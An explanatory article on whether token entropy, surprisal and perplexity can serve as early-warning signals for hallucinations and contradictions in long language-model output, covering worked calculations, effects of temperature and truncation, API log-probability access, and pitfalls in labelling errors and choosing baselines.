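# Token entropy, probability and perplexity as early-warning signals for errors in long language-model output

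## What the three signals measure

A language model is a computer system that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Chatbots and story generators write by repeating this prediction thousands of times, producing a new set of probabilities each time. Researchers have tried to use these sets to find mistakes. If the probabilities look different where a long answer or story goes wrong, a program could flag the passage without any information about its subject. Most attempts use three quantities: entropy, the probability of the token that the model generated, and perplexity.

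Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate how a model generates text with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. After "all" is added, the model runs again on the longer text and gives "the" 0.77 and "your" 0.17. A chapter of the same textbook, *Large Language Models*, explains how the probabilities are computed. The network produces a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become the four probabilities above.

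A program then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after settings have reshaped the distribution. The chosen token becomes part of the context for everything that follows, so if a model writes the wrong eye colour for a character, its later predictions are based on text that contains the error.

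### Entropy, surprisal and perplexity

Suppose a story establishes that a woman named Mara has green eyes, and some chapters later the model writes "Her eyes were". For the next token, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "green", 0.3 to "brown", 0.1 to "blue" and 0 to every other token.

Entropy condenses this whole next-token distribution into one number:

entropy = −Σ p(w) · log₂ p(w), summed over all candidates w

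The three terms are 0.442, 0.521 and 0.332, which add up to an entropy of 1.30 bits. If "green" held all the probability, the entropy would be 0. Three equally likely colours would give 1.58 bits, the maximum for three candidates. Many papers use the natural logarithm instead and report entropy in nats. The same distribution has an entropy of 0.90 nats, so a threshold taken from a paper needs to keep its unit when it is used in another system.

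Token probability is simpler: 0.6 if the model writes "green", 0.3 if it writes "brown". Surprisal is the same information on a logarithmic scale:

surprisal = −log₂ p(token written)

The scale is convenient because the probability of a phrase is the product of its token probabilities, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. Perplexity uses that sum. It averages the surprisal over a stretch of text and undoes the logarithm:

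perplexity = 2^(mean surprisal in bits) = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose the model gave "Her" a probability of 0.5, "eyes" 0.4 and "were" 0.9, and then wrote "brown", which had a probability of 0.3. The four surprisals are 1.00, 1.32, 0.15 and 1.74 bits, their mean is 1.05 bits, and the perplexity of the phrase is 2.07. The table gives the result for each colour.

| Token written | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Entropy at that position (bits) | Perplexity of the four-token phrase |
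|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.6 | 0.74 | 1.30 | 1.74 |
| brown | 0.3 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 2.07 |
| blue | 0.1 | 3.32 | 1.30 | 2.73 |

*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes perplexity as a weighted average of the number of words that can come next. In its toy language of three equally likely colour words, every text has a perplexity of 3. If the model instead gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89, even though any of the three words could come next each time. On this reading, predicting the sentence with "brown" was about as hard as choosing between two equally likely tokens four times.

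The term "perplexity" sometimes refers to a different formula. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines perplexity as above, but for passages it reports the average of 1/p over the tokens. For "Her eyes were brown", that average is 2.24, while the perplexity as defined above is 2.07. The average is never lower than the perplexity, and a single very improbable token can dominate it.

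The entropy column in the table is the same in every row because entropy describes the distribution before a token is chosen, while surprisal describes the chosen token. Entropy is the average surprisal of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, which for the colours is 1.30 bits. At any one position, though, the chosen token's surprisal can be higher or lower than the entropy. If one candidate has probability 0.55 and nine have 0.05 each, the entropy is 2.42 bits, but the likeliest token has a surprisal of only 0.86 bits. If three candidates have probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.22 bits, but the least likely token has a surprisal of 6.64 bits if it is drawn. A detector based on entropy would flag the harmless token in the first case and miss the unlikely one in the second, while a detector based on surprisal would do the opposite. Greedy decoding prevents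 the second case because it always chooses the likeliest token, whose surprisal can never exceed the entropy.

Psychologists who study reading have long used this distinction. In *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times*, Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2022) call surprisal responsive, because it can affect a reader only after the word has appeared, and entropy anticipatory. They estimated both with the language model GPT-2 and compared them with human reading times in four datasets. Entropy helped to predict reading times in three of the four, and in two it was a better predictor than surprisal. *Can Entropy Explain Successor Surprisal Effects in Reading?* (2018) shows that the two are only loosely linked word by word, with a correlation of 0.45 between the entropy over the next word and that word's surprisal in a corpus of English stories. People wrote those stories, so the figure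 may not carry over to text that a model samples from its own distribution, but it is a good reason not to treat the signals as interchangeable.

### Why errors might leave a trace, and why they might not

These numbers could help flag errors because a model is plausibly more likely to make a mistake where it spreads its probability over several tokens. If the model can still tell from the earlier chapters that Mara's eyes are green, it should put nearly all the probability on "green". If it can't, probability shifts to the usual eye colours in fiction, and sampling picks "brown" or "blue" four times in ten. For sampled text, part of this link is arithmetic, since a model that puts 0.99 on the right token will write a wrong one once in a hundred draws.

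*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) was an early statement of the hypothesis that uncertain information shows up as uncertain tokens. In biographies written by GPT-3, token uncertainty helped separate false sentences from true ones, which the paper took as support. Li and colleagues extend the claim to contradictions in long stories. The pattern can be strong in question answering, as *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) found in 2,000 answers that a model wrote from retrieved documents. Judges found 94% of the answers with average token entropy below 0.6 grounded in fact, while 72% of those above 1.8 contained a hallucination, a statement that is false or has no support in the documents.

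Still, 6% of the low-entropy answers were ungrounded and 28% of the high-entropy ones were free of hallucination. A rival account predicts both results, because a model may give a false statement very high probability, and its uncertainty may concern wording rather than fact.

Uncertainty about wording occurs throughout a text. In the sentence that gives Mara's correct eye colour, the most surprising token is "eyes", at 1.32 bits, compared with 0.74 for "green". "Eyes" is not an error; the sentence could just as well have gone on to describe her hair. If the three candidates for the colour had been "green", "emerald" and "jade" at equal odds, the entropy would have been 1.58 bits, higher than in the example, even with no doubt about the fact. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes a case where the split over wording itself causes the error. The model's probability for the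 right answer is divided among several ways of beginning it, such as "Saint", "St" and "C", while a wrong answer has all its probability on one token. Greedy decoding compares single tokens, so it can choose the wrong answer even when the right one has more probability in total. High entropy at that point would be a useful warning, but it would reflect the split over wording rather than a missing fact. Semantic entropy is meant to remove the effect of wording by grouping several sampled answers by meaning before computing the spread, which requires generating those answers.

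A confident error is a harder problem for a warning system because it leaves nothing to detect. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses entropy and perplexity as baselines for hallucination detection and explains that they fail because a fluent falsehood can remain highly probable when it follows a common linguistic or factual pattern. If most heroines in the training text have brown eyes, the model might give "brown" a probability of 0.97 in Mara's story.

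In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) show that a model's distribution over tokens can be far from the distribution over possible outcomes. They asked two models to flip a coin, and GPT-4.1 answered "heads" in all ten trials. When the prompt did not say that the coin was fair, "heads" had a probability of 1.0 and the entropy was 0.0002 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. When asked to roll a die, GPT-4.1 always answered 4, with a probability of 0.96. All of these answers were valid, so this is not a study of errors. But it shows that entropy measures how concentrated the next-token distribution is, and that the distribution can be concentrated for reasons that have little to do with the world.

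The two accounts are compatible. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, compared outputs with and without hallucinations. Those with hallucinations had more frequent jumps in entropy, as the guessing hypothesis predicts, and longer unbroken runs of low entropy, as the rival hypothesis predicts. Both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance, but that doesn't show how large they were. A detector that looks only for high entropy would miss the long runs of low entropy.

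### What "early" can mean

People use "early warning" to mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

In the strictest sense of early warning, the signal comes before the wrong token. Entropy would have to rise at "Her" or "eyes", while the sentence could still continue differently. A system with such a signal could steer the text away from the error.

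A signal that appears at the wrong token is less useful than one that appears before it. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) lined up 1,136 hallucinated passages by their onset, the first token of each, and found that average entropy rose there from 1.18 to 1.66. Entropy has a small advantage over surprisal here because it is known once the model has produced its distribution, so a program can stop before picking the token, whereas the surprisal of the chosen token is known only after it is picked. But neither gives any notice beyond that single step.

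In the third sense, a warning is early if it arrives before a reader or fact-checker sees the text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) aims for this kind of warning. It contrasts flagging names, dates and citations as the model writes them with the usual checking pipelines, which wait for the text, extract its claims and search for evidence on each, a process that takes considerable resources. Such a warning can come several tokens after the error and still be in time if the system holds the sentence back. It is also the only kind of early warning that a sentence's perplexity can provide, because perplexity can't be calculated for the whole sentence until it ends.

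### How to score a warning

A signal becomes a warning when somebody sets a threshold and flags everything above it. Four proportions describe what happens then.

Recall is the share of errors that get flagged, and precision is the share of flags that mark real errors. Li and colleagues tested their contradiction checker, a language model that reads finished stories, on 1,000 planted errors. It raised 622 flags, of which 550 were right, so its recall was 55% and its precision 88%.

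The false-positive rate is the share of correct items that get flagged. Obeso and colleagues report that their data-labeling pipeline caught 729 of 904 inserted errors (81% recall) and flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities (the false-positive rate). The base rate is the share of all items in the text that are wrong, regardless of the detector used.

A fifth measure, AUROC (called AUC in some papers), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen non-error, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong sentences have entropies of 1.9 and 0.8, and three correct ones have 0.3, 0.5 and 1.1. The wrong sentence has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct sentence, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC makes it easy to compare detectors, but it doesn't show how many false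 alarms a user would get, because it does not depend on the base rate of errors.

A detector's precision depends heavily on how common errors are. According to *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), annotators found 73% of the 1,908 sentences in the *SelfCheckGPT* biographies at least partly inaccurate. A detector with a recall of 80.6% and a false-positive rate of 15.8% would catch about 1,120 of those and raise about 80 false alarms, for a precision of 93%. Contradictions in stories are far rarer. Li and colleagues counted 2.13 per 10,000 words for one of the two models whose entropy they measured. If a story of that length has 650 sentences and two of them contradict something earlier, the same detector would on average catch 1.6 of the two and raise 102 false alarms, for a precision under 2%.

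## Computing the signals from a model's output

A warning's precision depends on its threshold, and a threshold applies only to scores computed the same way as those used to set it. Two programs can run the same model on the same story and produce different entropies, because every step from the network's raw scores to an average involves a choice.

### From logits to log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can read the logit of every token in its vocabulary. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. For the textbook logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, that logarithm is 2.01, so the token "all", whose logit is 1.2, has a log-probability of 1.2 − 2.01 = −0.81, or a probability of 0.44. The subtraction is necessary because a token's probability depends on the other logits at the same position. Adding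 5 to every logit, for example, would leave the probabilities unchanged.

Commercial interfaces that expose token probabilities return them as logarithms, usually natural ones. Toney-Wails and Wails recovered GPT-4.1's probabilities by raising e to the returned values. Dividing a value in nats (the unit for natural logarithms) by 0.693 converts it to bits. The base is easiest to get wrong when computing perplexity, which is the logarithm's base raised to the mean surprisal. "Her eyes were brown" has a mean surprisal of 1.05 bits, or 0.73 nats. Its perplexity is about 2.07, computed as either 2^1.05 or e^0.73, but a program that computes e^1.05 will report about 2.9.

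### Temperature and truncation

Temperature is a constant T that divides every logit before the softmax. This raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.7, the probabilities for Mara's eye colour change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05, and the entropy falls from 1.30 to 1.10 bits. At 1.5, the entropy is 1.44 bits. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) notes that entropy approaches 0 as the temperature approaches 0, and approaches the logarithm of the vocabulary size as the temperature grows without bound. For a model with 131,072 tokens, that upper limit is 17 bits. Because temperature changes the entropy without changing the network's logits, an entropy threshold chosen at one temperature will flag too much or too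 little at another.

Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p set to 0.9, top-p sampling keeps "green" and "brown" and removes "blue". The two remaining tokens then have probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, and the entropy is 0.92 bits. Li and colleagues report their settings with their entropies (temperature 0.7, top-k 20, top-p 0.95), and anyone comparing new measurements with theirs needs all three settings.

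The distribution that a program receives may not be the one that produced the text. According to Moslonka and colleagues, the OpenAI interface and vLLM, a program for running open models, typically compute log-probabilities from the raw logits, as if the temperature were 1, whatever sampling temperature the user chose. This helps a warning system because a user can lower the temperature without changing the scale of the entropies, although the text will still change, and so will the contexts for the model's later predictions. If a program needs the distribution at the sampling temperature, T, it can divide the raw log-probabilities by T and normalise again. It can't reverse truncation in the same way, because the earlier value of a probability can't be recovered once it has been set to zero.

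### Working from the top candidates

Entropy is a sum over the whole vocabulary, but commercial interfaces return only the K most likely tokens at each position. There are at least three ways to handle the missing probability of the remaining tokens. Moslonka and colleagues add up the entropy terms of the K tokens and ignore the rest. In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) use the top 20 log-probabilities as their detector's input and rescale the returned probabilities to add up to 1 before computing the entropy. Toney-Wails and Wails add an "other" token that holds all the missing probability.

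Suppose an interface returns three candidate tokens for each position. At one position in Mara's story, "green" has a probability of 0.6, "brown" 0.2 and "blue" 0.1, and ten rarer colours have 0.01 each. At another position, where a new scene could open in many ways, 16 tokens are equally likely.

| Method | Eye colour (bits) | Scene opening (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over all tokens | 1.90 | 4.00 |
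| Top 3, not rescaled | 1.24 | 0.75 |
| Top 3, rescaled | 1.22 | 1.58 |
| Top 3 plus an "other" token | 1.57 | 0.99 |

All three estimates are too low, but only the rescaled one ranks the two positions correctly. Without rescaling, the flat distribution has the lower score, because the three returned tokens hold less than a fifth of the probability and contribute little to the sum. Adding an "other" token still gives the flat distribution the lower score, because it treats 13 distinct possibilities as one. Rescaling, however, discards the information that most of the probability is missing, and its result cannot exceed log₂ K, which is 4.32 bits for 20 candidates.

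With 20 candidates the differences are usually small. In the 12 models that Shapiro and colleagues measured, the most likely token held 57–65% of the probability, the top five held 88–98% and the top 20 held 95–99.7%. In 180,000 tokens that Moslonka and colleagues generated with a Mistral model, the total probability outside the top ten candidates had a median below 0.0001.

Moslonka and colleagues also derive a ceiling for the missing entropy. They spread the missing probability Q evenly over the tokens that the interface left out but the model could still have sampled, which is the arrangement with the highest entropy:

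missing entropy ≤ Q · [log₂(1/Q) + log₂(number of remaining tokens)]

If an interface returns 20 candidates, sampling keeps 50 and 5% of the probability is missing, the missing tokens can add at most 0.46 bits to the entropy. With the median Mistral figure in place of 5%, the limit is about 0.002 bits. The number of missing tokens depends on which distribution the log-probabilities describe. If they come from raw logits, before truncation, the rest of the vocabulary counts as missing. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, the limit for a missing 5% then rises to 1.07 bits, which is large compared with many of the entropies that researchers try to tell apart. The loss is greatest where the distribution is flattest, so high entropies are underestimated more than low ones.

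Surprisal avoids most of these problems because it needs only the probability of the chosen token. Shapiro and colleagues note that vLLM returns this probability even when the token is not among the most likely candidates.

### Averaging over a span

Most published comparisons use the average over a sentence or a longer span, which can hide a single uncertain token. Suppose a 20-token sentence has an entropy of 0.2 bits at 19 positions and 1.3 bits at the token for the eye colour. Its mean is 0.26 bits, only slightly above the 0.2 bits it would have with no uncertain position. Moslonka and colleagues also noted that a single spike can mark a hallucination in an otherwise confident answer, and they added the maximum over the answer to the inputs of their trained detector.

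Averaging over several spans also requires choosing whether to weight spans or tokens equally. Short spans count for far more when spans are weighted equally. If a two-token span has a mean entropy of 3 bits and an 18-token span has a mean of 1 bit, the average over the two spans is 2 bits, but the average over their 20 tokens is 1.2 bits.

It is also unclear how wide a span should be, because an odd word can affect the predictions that follow it. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) gave four models pairs of prompts that differed in one or a few tokens, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". On two grammar tasks, the differing tokens accounted for at most half of the difference in perplexity, and some of the rest came from the final full stop.

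#### Two averages called perplexity

Prins and colleagues record perplexity for each token as well as for whole sequences. The perplexity of a single token is 1/p, where p is the token's probability. Averaging token perplexities, as Li and colleagues do for passages, therefore gives the mean of 1/p instead of the exponential of the mean surprisal.

Perplexity, the geometric mean of the inverse token probabilities, can be much lower than their arithmetic mean. In a passage of 100 tokens that each have a probability of 0.5, both means are 2. If one token instead has a probability of 0.001, as might happen with an unusual name, its surprisal is 9.97 bits. This raises the mean surprisal from 1 to 1.09 bits and the perplexity from 2 to 2.13. In the arithmetic mean, that token contributes 1,000 to the sum and the other 99 contribute 198, so the mean rises from 2 to 11.98.

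A deeper problem with the mean of 1/p is that its expected value is just the number of tokens that sampling allows. When a model samples a token from its own distribution, the expected value of 1/p is Σ p · (1/p), and every token with a non-zero probability adds exactly 1 to that sum. For Mara's eye colour it is 3, whether the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 or 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. For an untruncated vocabulary of 131,072 tokens it is 131,072, but the mean over a text of ordinary length would not come near that, because the tokens responsible for it are so rare. The measured mean depends heavily on whether one of them turns up. Truncation makes the mean steadier, but it then partly measures how many tokens the truncation setting let through.

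#### Words split into several tokens

Tokens often cover only part of a word. Suppose a model writes the surname Marlowe as "Mar", "low" and "e", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.95 and 0.99. The surprisals are 2.32, 0.07 and 0.01 bits. Their sum, 2.41 bits, is the surprisal of the whole name, while their mean is 0.80 bits. A one-token name with a probability of 0.2 would have a mean of 2.32 bits. A detector that averages over tokens therefore tends to score long names as safer than short ones, because their endings are easy to predict. Adding the surprisals or taking the maximum avoids this.

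Entropy is harder to add up across tokens. Toney-Wails and Wails note that an interface returns log-probabilities only along the sequence that the model generated, while the entropy of a multi-token answer depends on all the sequences it could have generated. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to two first tokens, one leading to a single name and the other to four equally likely names. The entropy over the five names is 2 bits, but the token entropies add up to 1 bit along the first path and 3 bits along the second. The sum averages 2 bits over many samples, but no single sample gives that value. If candidates share a first token, as "Marlowe" and "Marsden" might, the entropy can be zero at the first position, with all the uncertainty at the second.

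### Checking surprisal against entropy

A simple test can reveal whether a program has scored a text with the distribution that produced it. If the model samples from the distribution p, and the program also scores with p, the expected surprisal at each position is the entropy:

expected surprisal = Σ p(w) · (−log₂ p(w)) = entropy

Over a long text, the differences between surprisal and entropy should therefore average to zero. If the model samples from a different distribution q, the expected surprisal is Σ q(w) · (−log₂ p(w)), which generally differs from the entropy of p. The table applies this to Mara's eye colour.

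| How the model chose the token | Distribution used for scoring | Expected surprisal (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | Temperature 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 | 1.13 | 1.30 | −0.16 |
| Top-p 0.9 | Temperature 1, not truncated | 1.07 | 1.30 | −0.23 |
| Greedy decoding | Temperature 1 | 0.74 | 1.30 | −0.56 |
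| Sampling at temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | 1.33 | 1.10 | +0.23 |

A persistent gap between the two averages means that sampling and scoring used different distributions. If the average surprisal is well below the average entropy, the user most likely sampled at a low temperature or with truncation, while the interface returned raw log-probabilities. This setup is often deliberate. The test needs only the two averages over the whole text, so it also works on published results such as those of Li and colleagues.

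The text has to be long enough to distinguish a real gap between average surprisal and average entropy from chance. In the example of Mara's eye colour, the difference between surprisal and entropy has a standard deviation of 0.81 bits. Over 100 such positions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.08 bits, so a gap of 0.16 bits could be chance. Over 1,000 positions, the standard error falls to 0.026 bits, and the same gap would be very unlikely to be chance.

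The test has other limits. Entropy from the top K candidates may be too low, which can create a positive gap or hide a negative one. A gap of zero does not prove that the distributions match, because differences in opposite directions can cancel. The test also fails on passages selected for their content. If annotators mark only the places where the model wrote "brown" or "blue", the average surprisal is 2.13 bits, while the entropy is still 1.30 bits. This gap appears because the annotators left out every "green", even though sampling and scoring used the same distribution.

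### Which commercial interfaces return log-probabilities

OpenAI's interface has an option to return log-probabilities, but its newest models don't support it. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a developer can request the log-probability of each token in the visible message and up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though the interface sometimes returns fewer. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the lack of log-probabilities among the changes that came with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

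For the rest of the GPT-6 family, support depends on whether reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a problem before its visible answer, is turned off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings unless reasoning effort is set to "none". That option is available for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. For GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which came out in November, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to omit the log-probability settings entirely. Developers who want these signals from a current OpenAI model therefore have to use one of the three that can run without reasoning.

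Much of the research used older models that will soon be unavailable. Another version of OpenAI's interface reference, also titled *Create chat completion*, lists 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o and for GPT-4.1, the model used in the coin-flip experiment.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that Google had added log-probabilities for its Gemini models to Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025. According to Google Cloud's reference for the platform, the response includes the chosen token and a list of top candidates at each step. The reference also suggests that a low log-probability can be a sign of hallucination. LangChain, a programming library that connects to Gemini, lists the permitted number of candidates as 1 to 20.

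Access also depends on which Google interface a developer uses. A post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that the newer Interactions interface lacks the logprobs settings that the older one has on Vertex AI. Another post, *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, describes intermittent access over almost a year. These are individual complaints, but they are a good reason to test whether the exact combination of model and interface returns logprobs before building on it, including when a Gemini model reasons before answering.

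As of 2025, Anthropic's API for its Claude models did not return log-probabilities. Unless that has changed, a warning system for Claude has to get its probabilities from another model.

### Scoring a finished text

A program can compute all three signals after the text has been written. It feeds the prompt and the text through a model in one pass. At each position, the model produces a distribution for the next token based on the preceding tokens in the text, even where it would have chosen different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. If the scoring model also wrote the text, the results should match those from generation almost exactly, provided that three details are right.

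The program has to supply the original prompt. If the prompt established that Mara has green eyes and the program leaves the prompt out, the model will assign "green" a lower probability than it did when it generated the text. The program also has to match each token with the distribution from the position before it, because the distribution the model produces after the seventh token is its prediction for the eighth. It should keep the original tokens where it can, since converting saved text back into tokens may split some words differently.

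Proxy scoring uses a different model from the one that generated the text. Shapiro and colleagues ran labelled responses from existing datasets through Llama 3.1-8B for one version of their detector and Qwen 2.5-7B for another, so at least one of the two models was scoring text it had not generated. *SelfCheckGPT* also tested proxy scoring on its GPT-3 biographies. A proxy can also score text during generation, so it can support a warning before the text is finished.

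The resulting numbers measure the proxy's uncertainty, not the writer's. This can help detect errors that the writer was confident about. If the writer gave the wrong word "brown" a probability of 0.97, its own surprisal was only 0.04 bits, too low to signal an error. A proxy that gives "brown" a probability of 0.3 would have a surprisal of 1.74 bits. But a proxy may also raise a false alarm when the writer correctly states an obscure fact. If the proxy gives that fact a probability of 0.1, the surprisal is 3.32 bits. A proxy is at a particular disadvantage with a reasoning model, because it usually can't see the reasoning that led to the visible answer.

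When a proxy model scores the text, comparing surprisal with entropy no longer tests the program, because the writer's tokens don't come from the proxy's distribution and a gap is expected. Thresholds also don't carry over between models. A weaker proxy generally assigns higher surprisal to the whole text, so a builder has to measure both the errors and the baseline with the same proxy.

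## Marking errors and comparing them with the rest of the text

After computing the signals, researchers have to decide which tokens count as errors and what to compare them with. Either choice can create a spurious difference between errors and other text, or hide a real one, even when the model's probabilities stay the same.

### Who marks the errors

The most direct way to mark errors is to have people read the text. Annotators marked the false or unsupported spans in RAGTruth, a collection of about 18,000 texts that six language models wrote from source documents. They could check each text against its document. Contradictions in a long story are harder to find, because the reader has to remember a detail from many pages earlier. When Li and colleagues paid two professional web novelists to look for planted contradictions, the novelists found 17% of them.

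Checking facts about the world requires outside evidence. Obeso and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet a web-search tool and had it pick out names, dates, quantities and citations, then label each as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. They counted the last two labels as hallucinations. The model sometimes marked passages that were not in the answer, so they discarded every label whose quotation did not match the text.

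Marking a contradiction requires two passages but no search. Li and colleagues' checker extracts passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs, and records both quotations with their character positions. In Mara's story, it would quote the sentence that describes her eyes as green and the later one that describes them as brown. The later sentence would be marked as the error because the method treats the earlier statement as fact.

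### From a false claim to particular tokens

Error labels often apply to whole claims, so researchers have to transfer them to individual words. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, using ChatGPT biographies that an earlier project had split into short statements, each marked true or false. For example, the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" contains a true statement about the date and a false one about the place. GPT-4o matched the statements to the words, and the team checked and corrected the result. They labeled "Ramos Mejia" as an error and the date as correct, and counted neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct by default.

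A program then converts character positions into token positions, as *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes for answers to a set of factual questions. The program also needs a rule for words only partly inside a marked span. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin counts a word as wrong if the span covers more than half its characters.

Even an accurately placed span can be wider than the mistake. Obeso and colleagues give the example "born in 2002", where perhaps only the final token, "02", is wrong. Other errors have no single wrong token. A claim that somebody joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1946 can be false even though the person, the academy and the year are all real. In such cases the labelling model tends to mark the whole phrase. In one set of answers, the median marked span was five tokens, but the longest 10% of spans were about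 13 tokens or more.

Span length matters because many detectors score a span by its highest-scoring token. If 10% of tokens exceed some entropy threshold, and tokens vary independently, a two-token span has a 19% chance of containing at least one such token and a 13-token span has a 75% chance. If the spans marked as errors are longer than the correct spans, they will tend to score higher even if the model was no less certain.

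### What wrong labels do to the measured difference

Any error that the labeller misses stays in the "correct" group, where it pulls the average towards that of the errors and shrinks the difference. Correct items that the labeller marks as errors shrink it from the other side. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, proved a relation between results on clean and on mislabelled data. For AUROC it becomes:

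measured AUROC − 0.5 = (a − b) · (true AUROC − 0.5)

In the formula, a is the share of items marked wrong that are real errors, and b is the share of items marked correct that are real errors. The difference between the two groups' averages shrinks by the same factor, a − b. The table applies the formula to a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80.

| Items that are wrong | Errors the labeller finds | Correct items it marks wrong | a | b | Measured AUROC |
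|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0% | 100% | 31% | 0.71 |
| 15% | 55% | 0% | 100% | 7% | 0.78 |
| 1% | 55% | 0% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.80 |
| 15% | 80.6% | 15.8% | 47% | 4% | 0.63 |

Missed errors seriously distort the comparison when errors are common, but when errors are rare, they make up too little of the group marked correct to matter, even if the labeller misses almost half of them. Correct items marked wrong do more harm. The last row uses the rates from the planted-error test that Obeso and colleagues ran on their own labels, and the 15% error rate for entities in the biographies. At those rates, more than half of the items marked wrong would be correct, and a good detector would look poor.

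The formula assumes that the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the signal. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that random label errors can only pull AUROC towards 0.5, whereas errors that correlate with the signal can push it up or down. The main example is answer length. The probability of a whole answer falls with every added token, so a detector based on it treats long answers as uncertain. Some automatic graders that count the words an answer shares with a reference also give long answers lower scores. The detector then seems to find mistakes when it and the grader are both partly measuring length. Under several such graders, answer length alone was competitive with uncertainty measures, but it came last when a language model judged correctness.

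The same thing can happen with entropy. Suppose correct passages average 1.0 bits, half of the errors average 1.5 bits, and the other half, written confidently, average 0.9 bits. The true gap between errors and correct passages is 0.2 bits. A labeller who overlooks the confident errors because they read smoothly will measure a gap of about 0.5 bits. Counting unverifiable facts as errors can also inflate the gap if obscure but true facts have high entropy.

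Santilli and colleagues recommend using language models as judges, but only after comparing their labels with human labels on the same task. They also warn against using the same model to judge the answers and to supply the uncertainty scores, since its mistakes could then affect both.

### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the average over the whole text. Li and colleagues used it for their entropy comparison. For the larger of their two models, passages with errors averaged 1.28 bits and the whole text 1.14 bits, a gap of 0.14 bits. Because the whole text includes the errors, this understates the gap between errors and everything else:

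gap from the remaining text = gap from the whole text / (1 − share of tokens in error spans)

Removing the errors from the baseline is good practice, but it rarely changes the conclusion. If error spans cover 1% of the tokens, removing them changes the gap by about 0.001 bits. At 10%, the gap would rise from 0.14 to about 0.15 bits.

The mix of words in each group matters more. The text outside error spans contains many commas, articles and prepositions, which are usually easy to predict and seldom wrong. In the biographies, about a third of proper nouns and numbers belonged to false entities, compared with 12% of prepositions. If names are also harder to predict, error spans will have higher average entropy even where wrong and right names have the same entropy. For example, if names average 2.0 bits and other words 0.5 bits, whether right or wrong, error spans made up of 60% names will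 average 1.4 bits, and remaining text with 20% names will average 0.8 bits. The 0.6-bit gap is due entirely to the higher share of names in the error spans.

Position in the sentence can have the opposite effect. Yeh and colleagues found that 9% of the first six words of a sentence were wrong, compared with 36% of the last six, but judging by token probabilities, models were least confident at the start and overconfident later. Suppose correct tokens average 1.5 bits in the first half of a sentence and 0.9 in the second, and errors average 0.2 bits more than correct tokens in each half. If 80% of the errors fall in the second half and correct tokens are spread evenly, errors average 1.22 bits over the whole sentence and correct tokens 1.20, so the difference shrinks from 0.2 bits to 0.02.

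Matching removes both distortions. For each wrong name, a program selects correct names with about the same number of tokens, at about the same place in their sentences, and subtracts their average signal from that of the wrong name. For "brown", the controls would be other descriptive words near the end of a sentence that agree with the story so far. *Look Before You Leap* offers a useful preliminary check for a different signal, based on the model's internal workings. It compares the signal across answer words, names, numbers and function words in correct outputs only, so errors can't explain any differences.

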